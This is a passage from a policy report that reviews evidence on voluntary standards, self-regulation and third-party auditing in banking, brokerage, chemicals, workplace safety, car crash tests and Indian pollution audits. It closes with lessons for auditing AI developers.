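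The evidence for the controls is better. The evaluation cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the five controls dealt with 99 percent of internet-based vulnerabilities. The study shows how well the controls work once installed, but not how many organisations install them because of the scheme. Researchers could learn more by comparing claims before and after certification at firms that joined only to win a government contract, since caution played a smaller part in their decision to join.

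Clark also said organisations that require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the survey, only 8 percent of users had noticed such a reduction, and 57 percent found it too difficult to judge.

### Bank capital and the Basel accords

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left after it paid its debts. When borrowers default, the losses reduce this capital first, and a bank that runs out of it fails. Owners often prefer less capital because each dollar they invest then earns more in good years. If the bank collapses, depositors, other banks and taxpayers may bear part of the cost.

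The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that meets in Switzerland, published its first international capital standard in 1988. The committee has no power to enforce its standards. National regulators write them into their own rules and can restrict or close a bank that breaks them. The basic measure is

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

Suppose a bank has $100 million each in government bonds, home mortgages and loans to companies. The 1988 accord weighted these at 0, 50 and 100 percent, so the bank's risk-weighted assets are 0 + 50 + 100 = $150 million. The accord required capital of at least 8 percent of that amount, or $12 million, which is 4 percent of the bank's total assets.

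These crude weights encouraged banks to take more risk. A loan to almost any company had a weight of 100 percent, so a bank could replace loans to sound companies with riskier, higher-interest loans without needing more capital. In 2004 the committee responded with Basel II, which let banks use their own models, with their supervisor's approval, to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. If our bank's model reduces the average weight of its company loans to 40 percent, its risk-weighted assets fall to $90 million and its required capital to $7.2 million, even though its loans are the same.

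The argument for such models resembles Coglianese and Lazer's case for process standards, since a bank knows its borrowers better than a regulator does. But the bank also profits from reporting less risk. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared German bank loans under the new system with loans still under the standard weights, which they could do because the banks had moved different groups of loans at different times. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models had lower risk weights but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

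The capital ratio also left out the risk that a bank could lose its funding. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, won approval for its models in June 2007 and soon announced a 30 percent increase in its interim dividend, because it appeared to have more capital than it needed. But it relied heavily on short-term loans from investors. That summer it could no longer renew them, and in September it needed emergency support from the Bank of England, which set off a run by depositors.

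After the financial crisis of 2008, the Basel Committee raised the minimum for common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, from 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent. It also required banks to keep enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and to hold capital of at least 3 percent of total assets, regardless of risk weights. In 2017 the committee barred banks from using their own models to reduce their risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard weights.

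If we keep the 1988 weights and ignore differences in what counts as capital, the floor raises our bank's requirement from $7.2 million to $8.7 million, and the leverage ratio raises it to $9 million. The bank can still gain from a favourable model, but less than before.

Using both a risk-weighted capital ratio and a leverage ratio is safer than using one because each has a different weakness. A leverage ratio alone would require the same capital for a risky loan as for a government bond, which would encourage the bank to make the loan. Both measures can still miss a danger. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with a capital ratio well above the minimum. It had bought many government-backed bonds, which carry little risk of default but had lost value when interest rates rose. American rules let the bank leave most of those losses out of its capital.

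Countries have also been slow to adopt the 2017 reforms. The European Union began applying them in 2025, and Britain postponed its start to 2027.

### FINRA and American brokers

American brokers answer first to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which their own industry pays for. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, and AI companies have taken it as the model for a body of their own. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join, so a careless firm can't avoid the rules by not joining. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. It sets examinations for brokers, writes rules of conduct and inspects firms. It can fine or suspend members and bar individuals from working for them.

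Members' fees pay for most of this work, so FINRA does not have to ask Congress for money. In the mid-2010s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator, inspected only about a tenth of investment advisers each year, while the SEC and FINRA together inspected about half of all brokers. The SEC also supervises FINRA, must approve most of its rules, and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

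*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records to study every American financial adviser from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 percent did. Past offenders were five times as likely to commit new misconduct as the average adviser. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found new jobs in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more offenders than usual.

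These findings show that FINRA's discipline and public records did not keep many repeat offenders out. Whether a government agency would have done better cannot be determined from them, because the United States has no comparable group of brokers that FINRA does not oversee. Allen Stanford's fraud suggests that a public regulator can fail in the same way. Stanford sold investors about $7 billion of certificates from his bank in Antigua before the scheme collapsed in 2009. A review for FINRA found that FINRA had received credible warnings years before the collapse, and staff at the SEC, the public regulator, had suspected fraud since 1997.

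FINRA's website lists customers' complaints against brokers, but a broker can ask arbitrators to erase one, for instance because it is false. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that arbitrators granted most of these requests. Brokers who had previously had complaints erased were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, which suggests that not all of the erased complaints were baseless. Many of the customers had already settled and had no reason to oppose the request, so arbitrators often heard only the broker's side. In 2023 FINRA tightened the procedure, requiring a unanimous panel of three arbitrators in many cases and letting state regulators take part.

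### Enforcement, measurement and adaptation

In 2022 two Washington think tanks, CSET (Center for Security and Emerging Technology) and CNAS (Center for a New American Security), held workshops on what AI could learn from standards in banking, computer security, workplace safety, green building and medical devices. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour et al., 2023), the resulting report, relies mainly on what practitioners said at the workshops, so it is more useful for understanding how standards fail than for estimating how often they do.

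The strongest enforcers in these cases controlled something firms needed: card payments, a banking licence or permission to sell securities. The American government had less influence over software companies because it was one customer among many. Narayanan and colleagues warn that firms may seek out the most lenient certifier unless an accreditation body keeps certifiers consistent. They also praise the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, for separating advice from enforcement. Small firms can get free advice from consultants who do not report violations to its inspectors, so asking for help does not lead to a fine.

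Enforcers can also put pressure on whole countries. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere treat those countries with more caution. Narayanan and colleagues report that 72 of 98 listed countries had improved their controls enough to come off the lists. That figure measures changes in rules and enforcement, not the effect on money laundering itself. Narayanan and colleagues propose a similar body for AI.

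In all these cases inspectors measured something easier to observe than the harm itself, such as documents, controls on the day of an assessment, modelled losses or recorded complaints. Small changes to a product can also make a measurement outdated. American regulators may clear a medical device without new clinical tests because it closely resembles an earlier one, and then clear a third because it resembles the second. After enough steps, the newest device may differ greatly from any that was tested. AI developers also revise their models repeatedly, often without knowing how a change will affect safety, so Narayanan and colleagues want government agencies to decide in advance which changes require a new test.

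Firms adapted to each measure in the cheapest way they could find. Software companies withdrew flawed features from evaluation, banks reported lower risks, and brokers erased complaints. A presenter at the workshops observed that banks allowed to choose within a range usually pick the more profitable end, even though it is riskier. A committee setting a limit should therefore assume that most firms will go right up to it.

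Regulators have to revise their measures as firms adapt, but are often slow to do so. OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010. The US government's voluntary cybersecurity framework took four years to update, which Narayanan and colleagues consider too slow for AI. They suggest an online portal where companies could report technical advances between editions, to give the next revision a starting point.

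## Statistical studies of firms that adopted voluntary standards

When only some firms in an industry adopt a standard, researchers can compare them with the rest. With data on thousands of plants, they can also detect changes too small to notice at a single plant. But firms choose whether to adopt a voluntary standard, so these comparisons may be skewed by the same selection effect as the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials.

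### Separating the standard from the firm

In a hypothetical group of 200 factories, half are careful and have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers, and half are careless and have 6. A safety standard has no effect on injuries, but it appeals to careful owners, so 80 of the careful factories adopt it and only 20 of the careless ones do. Adopters average 2.8 injuries and non-adopters 5.2.

A selection effect can also hide a benefit. A useful standard may look harmful if the factories that join are mostly careless ones seeking help or a better reputation.

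One remedy is matching, in which researchers pair each adopter with a non-adopter in the same business that has a similar size and injury record. In our example this would pair careful factories with careful ones, and the false benefit would disappear. But researchers can match only on what they can observe. If the factories have similar records but their managers have different attitudes, matching doesn't remove that difference.

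Difference-in-differences compares changes in injury rates instead of their levels. Suppose the rate falls everywhere by 0.5 injuries per 100 workers over the next few years. Adopters go from 2.8 to 2.3 and non-adopters from 5.2 to 4.7, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. The estimate is wrong if adopters would have improved faster even without the standard. For example, a new director who cares about safety might adopt the standard and also replace the old machines. If the adopters' rate falls to 1.8 as a result, the estimate includes a reduction of 0.5 that came from the new machines, not the standard.

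The third method needs an instrumental variable, which is something that makes firms more likely to adopt but affects injuries in no other way. Suppose a large customer starts to ask its suppliers for the certificate, and 70 percent of them adopt it, compared with 30 percent of other factories. If the suppliers average 3.6 injuries and the others 4.0, the estimated effect of adoption is

(3.6 − 4.0) ÷ (0.70 − 0.30) = −1 injury per 100 workers.

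The calculation assumes that the customer's suppliers were otherwise no safer than other factories. If they already had 0.2 fewer injuries, the true effect is half the calculated effect. No test can prove the assumption, so readers have to judge whether it is plausible. Randomly assigning standards to firms avoids the problem, but researchers have rarely been able to do this.

### Responsible Care and pollution

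In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contain over 100 management practices for things such as preventing pollution, running processes safely and preparing for emergencies. Responsible Care is a process standard, so the pollution code, for example, requires continuing reductions in waste but doesn't say how large they must be.

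For more than ten years, firms were not required to have outsiders check their compliance. Each firm assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They measured each plant's emissions from its reports to a federal inventory of toxic releases, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared them with the amount expected for the plant's size and line of business.

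Members tended to be larger and better known than other firms, and dirtier than others in the same business. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members cut theirs only about 2 points faster. Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the whole period, so anyone looking only at members would have seen steady progress and might have credited the programme.

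King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that membership slowed firms' improvement. When they compared each firm with itself over time, the difference in improvement relative to the industry was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. Some of the data were poor. King and Lenox estimated some plants' past size from reported yearly changes in production, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

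*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and uses instrumental variables. One set of instruments relies on the rule that a company joining Responsible Care enrolls all its plants at once. If political pressure on a plant in New Jersey leads its owner to join, the owner's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, even though its own pollution did not prompt the decision. Another instrument is whether a firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

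By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by an average of 4 percent a year, so the increase equals about four years of the average decline. One possible reason is that membership protected firms from public pressure to clean up.

The size of the increase is uncertain. In the earlier working paper, with 2,735 plants and somewhat different measures, the estimated average effect on pollution per employee lay between a 2 percent decrease and a 12 percent increase. The instruments can also fail if, for example, a firm develops a cleaner process for New Jersey and then installs it in Louisiana, because the two plants' pollution is then connected. But none of these studies found that the programme reduced members' pollution on average.

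### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much more favourable result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which firms must report to the workplace safety regulator. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, and other plants had 1.12. After correcting for selection, however, they estimated that members would have had 4.31 without Responsible Care. On that estimate, the programme prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent.

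Their instrument was the share of a firm's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required firms to control these pollutants, so a firm that emitted many of them could join at little extra cost. The equipment that controls them mostly burns or absorbs fumes as they leave the plant, so it should have little effect on falls, fires or explosions inside.

There are several reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. The study contains only 304 accidents. The main result is significant at the 10 percent level, a lenient threshold, and the result for fatal accidents isn't significant at all. The model's predictions are also inconsistent. It predicts that without the programme, members would have had 6.7 accidents of the kinds most relevant to the codes per 100 plants, but only 4.3 accidents of all kinds, although the second figure should include the first. When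 the economists matched similar plants instead of using the instrument, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Later work also casts doubt on the instrument. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found in a 2017 appendix that firms with a larger share of hazardous air pollutants were less likely to join, whereas Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had found the opposite. The two samples cover different years, so both results may be right, but the reversal weakens the explanation of why the instrument works. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), Li, Khanna and Vidovic ran a similar accident model on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that the benefit may have been limited to the early years, or that other firms had caught up.

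If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, the reason may be that preventing accidents cost firms less (c in the compliance inequality was smaller) and they had more to lose by ignoring them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and that some of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, so releasing them cost the firm little. Preventing accidents depends more on managers' attention, which Responsible Care demanded by making chief executives sign the reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Fewer accidents also save a firm money on insurance and liability, and its workers want to avoid being hurt.

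The programme may also have reduced the harm that chemical companies suffered from each other's accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one company harmed others more after a major crisis in the industry, and that this harm shrank once the industry had founded its self-regulatory body. Companies could therefore gain from the programme even if their emissions stayed the same.

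### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association decided to require outside certification. Accredited auditors began visiting members' headquarters and plants in 2005, and every member had to pass by the end of 2007. Certificates last three years. The reform seemed to address King and Lenox's criticism, and it gave researchers a clear date for a before-and-after comparison.

In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna compared changes in emissions at members' plants with changes at other plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), Li and colleagues made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect.

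The auditors checked whether a company had a working system for managing its risks, and did not set a limit on emissions. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the pollution study, also reports that government rules covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. Certification may therefore have checked firms mostly on things the law already required.

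The accident study could still have missed a small benefit. In its 2014 draft, members' plants had only about 55 accidents in 16 years, so a reduction of a fifth after 2005 would have meant only a handful fewer. The association also refused to tell the researchers which firms were members between 2002 and 2004, so they had to assume that firms listed both before and after that period had remained members throughout.

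### Management-system standards

The environmental standard ISO 14001 has had outside auditors from the start. A certified firm must set its own environmental goals, assign responsibility for them, measure its progress and correct failures.

In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others did, even after Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's past emissions and violations and modeled the decision to certify to correct for selection. This instrumental-variable correction is only as reliable as its assumptions about why firms seek certification.

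Other results for ISO 14001 are mixed. Vidovic and colleagues review a 2006 study by Toffel that also found larger reductions at certified plants, and a 2009 study by Russo that found emissions fell further the longer a plant had been certified. But a 2005 study by King and co-authors found that certification was associated with slightly less improvement. Several earlier, more favorable studies relied on questionnaires, which often asked the managers who had chosen the standard to judge its results.

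Responsible Care's certification was modelled on ISO 14001, so the difference in their results needs explaining. Companies chose to adopt ISO 14001, perhaps when they were ready to improve, whereas the chemical association imposed its audits on every member at about the same time. Part of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 may therefore be a selection effect that the statistical corrections missed. ISO 14001 may also have worked better because it reached firms before the law required similar measures.

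ISO 9001 is a quality management standard that does not directly address workplace safety. Adopting it might make work safer by replacing improvised methods with planned ones, or more dangerous by making work faster and more repetitive. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, pairing adopters with similar firms that had not adopted the standard. Adopters were more likely to stay in business, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

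Such a small change in injuries gives little support for using ISO 9001 as a safety measure. The survival and growth results also suggest that adopters may have been better managed in ways that matching did not capture. An earlier study by King and Lenox, which Li and colleagues cite, found that plants with ISO 9000 certificates also polluted less, although the standard isn't about pollution.

OHSAS 18001, a standard for preventing injuries and illness at work, required employers to identify and control hazards, investigate incidents and submit to regular outside audits. ISO replaced it with a similar standard, ISO 45001, in 2018. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records with the US government's survey of workplace injuries. Workplaces that sought a certificate already had fewer injuries than others.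 They then reduced injuries and illnesses by about a further 20 percent compared with similar uncertified workplaces.

Both findings help a buyer choose a supplier, because a certificate indicates a safer workplace whether or not certification made it safer. Only the second, the effect of certification, matters to a government deciding whether to require the standard. Estimates from firms that volunteered may overstate the effect on firms that are forced to adopt the standard and do as little as they can. Employers keep the injury records themselves, so a change in how carefully they record minor injuries could make the estimated effect too high or too low.

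### Crash-test ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American research body funded by car insurers. It buys new cars, crash-tests them and publishes a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Carmakers can sell a car with a poor rating as long as it meets the government's separate safety rules. IIHS therefore sets a voluntary performance standard and does the testing itself, so manufacturers neither choose nor pay the tester.

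In the frontal test that IIHS introduced in 1995, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier that covers 40 percent of the car's width. In *Relationships of Frontal Offset Crash Test Results to Real-World Driver Fatality Rates*, Farmer (2005) compared the ratings with deaths in real head-on collisions. After he accounted for the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex, drivers of cars rated good were about 74 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. Drivers of cars rated acceptable or marginal were about 45 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor.

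Selection is less of a problem here than in the studies of factories. Careful drivers may buy safer cars, but their caution mostly affects whether they crash, and researchers can compare the survival of two drivers in the same head-on collision. A good rating could still be a proxy for other advantages of a newer design, such as better seat belts.

In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund (2011) included only vehicles with standard side airbags, so that differences in whether vehicles had them would not skew the comparison. When another vehicle struck the driver's side, drivers of vehicles rated good were 70 percent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 64 percent for vehicles rated acceptable and 49 percent for those rated marginal.

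These percentages compare cars rated good with cars rated poor. They show that the test measures something that matters on the road, which none of the management-system studies could show for an auditor's checklist. They don't measure how many lives the rating programme saved, because carmakers might have improved their designs without it and there is no unrated group of carmakers for comparison.

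Carmakers also adapted to the tests. In 2012 IIHS added a frontal test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. Only three of the first 11 models tested, all midsize luxury cars, were rated good or acceptable. Manufacturers strengthened their designs, but some did so mainly on the side that IIHS tested. In 2016 IIHS ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did equally well. IIHS then started rating the passenger side too. In 2021, when most new vehicles had good ratings in the existing side-impact test, IIHS introduced one with a heavier and faster barrier, and only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested was rated good.

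### Where the effects were larger

| Standard | Outcome | Who checked | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before certification | Pollution | The firms themselves | No benefit in King and Lenox; 15.9 percent more pollution in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger |
| Responsible Care, before certification | Serious accidents | The firms themselves | 69 percent fewer in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, but much less with matching |
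| Responsible Care, certification from 2005 | Pollution | Outside auditors | No discernible effect in Vidovic and colleagues |
| Responsible Care, certification from 2005 | Serious accidents | Outside auditors | No significant effect in Li and colleagues |
| ISO 14001 | Pollution | Outside auditors | Larger reductions in Potoski and Prakash; mixed results elsewhere |
| ISO 9001 | Injuries | Outside auditors | Slightly lower rate, no change in total cost, in Levine and Toffel |
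| OHSAS 18001 | Injuries and illness | Outside auditors | About 20 percent fewer in Viswanathan and colleagues |
| IIHS frontal and side tests | Driver deaths in a crash | A laboratory paid for by insurers | About 70 percent lower risk in cars rated good than in cars rated poor |

The case for sanctions rests mainly on evidence from programmes that lacked them. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with INPO, the nuclear operators' body, which twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant, leading in one case to a shutdown. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. No study in the table varied the penalty while keeping everything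 else the same, so they don't measure how much of the difference is due to sanctions.

The evidence for outside audits is weaker than their popularity suggests. Every scheme with a favourable result for injuries or pollution had outside audits, except the early Responsible Care, but adding them to Responsible Care made no measurable difference. Crash tests are associated with the largest differences in the table, and they are the only standard here whose results researchers have checked directly against deaths. That check required decades of road accidents, which were frequent enough to show which cars protected their drivers.

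All these studies measure harms that are common enough to count, such as routine emissions, workplace injuries and deaths in car crashes. They provide almost no evidence about rare catastrophes. If a disaster happened once in 10,000 plant-years, the 7,929 plant-years that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran observed among members would contain fewer than one disaster on average, and no method could show whether the programme had halved the risk. Progress on small harms can even mislead. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe.

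## Field experiments on inspection and auditing

Nobody has randomly assigned a safety standard to firms in an industry, but researchers have randomised how auditors and inspectors check compliance with rules that already applied to every firm. Randomisation largely removes the selection effect. The experiments also bear on why outside audits made no measurable difference to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Auditing may do little in general, or only when auditors have a reason to be lenient.

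### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered the more polluting plants to undergo yearly environmental audits, because government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

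Auditors under the scheme needed relevant degrees, an audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But the plant still chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. Collecting and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken. A plainer report on the same study, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or left the business because they could not do accurate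 work at a profit.

The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed this type of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A lottery put about half of the plants into a new scheme with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
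2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

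Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old scheme. The legal limit for smoke and dust from boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported 93 percent of plants as below the limit, including 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat readings, only 19 percent of plants fell in that band, and 59 percent were above the limit. If the plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the repeat readings would also have clustered just below the limit.

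Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the readings under the old scheme falsely showed compliance. The new scheme reduced such false reports by about 80 percent, but auditors still put 39 percent of smoke and dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the repeat readings. Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them by lottery than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

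About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, this would be a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre, against an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old scheme, and it falls to 0.14 if the most extreme 0.5% of readings are capped. The reduction was clearest for water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

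Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The compliance inequality would predict this, given how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases. When they found more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. Honest reports therefore raised the expected penalty mainly for the worst polluters. If the regulator had ignored the reports, better auditing would probably have changed the reported numbers but little else.

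Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes because their sample was too small, but there are some clues that the accuracy bonus and the rechecks mattered. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump under the old scheme. Under the old scheme, auditors also reported more accurately after a college had rechecked one of their plants, apparently because they realised it could happen again.

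Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no rechecks can keep the extra money without auditing more honestly, and rechecks do less good if a plant can still choose a lenient auditor. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. They estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

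After the reform, about 30 percent of the plants in the new scheme still filed no audit report each year, often without punishment. This weakened the reform, because honest auditing puts little pressure on a plant that can skip the audit.

In January 2015, according to the research funder 3ie, the regulator adopted random assignment and rechecking for its audits. Later evidence is less encouraging. India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined audit reports on 26 plants for 2017–2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 review of air pollution control, found that only six reports assessed the total air pollution released, and five of those calculated it wrongly. Some readings did not match the regulator's own inspection records. The regulator had not asked the auditors about the missing figures, and 17 percent of its technical posts were vacant.

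The CAG's sample included refineries, power stations and cement works, not just the smaller factories in the experiment, and the CAG made no comparison with earlier reports. Its findings therefore can't show whether the reform improved honesty, but they do show that an assigned auditor can still file a poor report and that an overstretched regulator may not notice.

Studies without random assignment also suggest that auditors favour whoever pays them. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in 28 million vehicle emissions tests. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely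 to lose the customers they failed. Competition between auditors can therefore make audits worse when auditors inspect their own customers.

### Random safety inspections in California

Firms don't pay the government inspectors who visit them, but critics object that these inspections lead to job losses. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) tested whether inspections reduce injuries and whether they reduce employment. California's workplace safety regulator had randomly selected some firms in high-injury industries for inspection. Using data from 1996 to 2006, the researchers compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions that inspectors had not visited in the previous two years.

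After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9 percent relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26 percent. The margin of error was wide enough that the data would also fit a fall in injuries of only about 2 percent. Costs fell more than the number of claims, which suggests that the inspections prevented some of the more serious injuries, although a few very expensive claims can distort the total cost.

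The researchers detected no harm to firms' employment, payroll, sales, credit ratings or survival. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports that these measures were slightly better at the inspected firms. A sample of this size could miss a small loss, but the results show no sign of a large one. The researchers estimated that extending such inspections nationwide would save about $6 billion, assuming the California results would hold elsewhere.

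Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had analysed the inspections much as scientists analyse a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, an official review of the study, rates the causal evidence as only "moderate". The regulator had chosen firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it had chosen from, so they built their comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms. However, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes the result more credible.

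The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that chose some workplaces for inspection by lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the programme's targets as the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, with injury rates two to four times the national average. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that inspections reduced serious injuries by about 9 percent over the next five years. They also estimated that the regulator could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

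### Extra inspections in Gujarat

The choice of targets mattered in Gujarat too. Alongside the audit experiment, the researchers hired recently retired engineers and scientists from the regulator to make extra inspections at randomly chosen plants, raising the average from about two visits a year to four. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, especially of the water pollution limits, but *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that they complied only slightly more often than other plants. In the early results, pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect.

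When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The experiment assigned the extra visits by lottery, so they mostly reached plants whose violations, if any, were too small to bring a serious penalty. If one plant in ten were an extreme violator, 100 random visits would find about 10 of them. If inspectors used complaints and past records to choose plants, and found an extreme violator on three visits in ten, 100 visits would find about 30.

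Duflo and colleagues used the experimental data to model the regulator's behaviour. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though this estimate depends on the model as well as the experiment. The regulator still had poor information about plants' pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

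California's random inspections may have worked better than those in Gujarat for several reasons. California selected firms only from dangerous industries, and these firms were probably rarely inspected otherwise, whereas many plants in Gujarat already saw inspectors regularly. In Gujarat, several steps also separated an inspector's visit from any penalty. No experiment has tested these explanations against each other.

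One advantage of random visits over targeted ones is that they can reveal violations at firms inspectors don't suspect. A regulator can therefore target most of its visits and choose the rest at random to test whether its suspicions are accurate.

### What carries over to AI audits

An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor gives that auditor the same reason to be lenient that a textile plant in Gujarat gave its auditor. The remedies do not depend on what the auditor measures. An outside body could choose the auditor, a levy on developers could fund the audit, and a second team could repeat part of it without warning. Someone with power over the developer would also have to act on the results.

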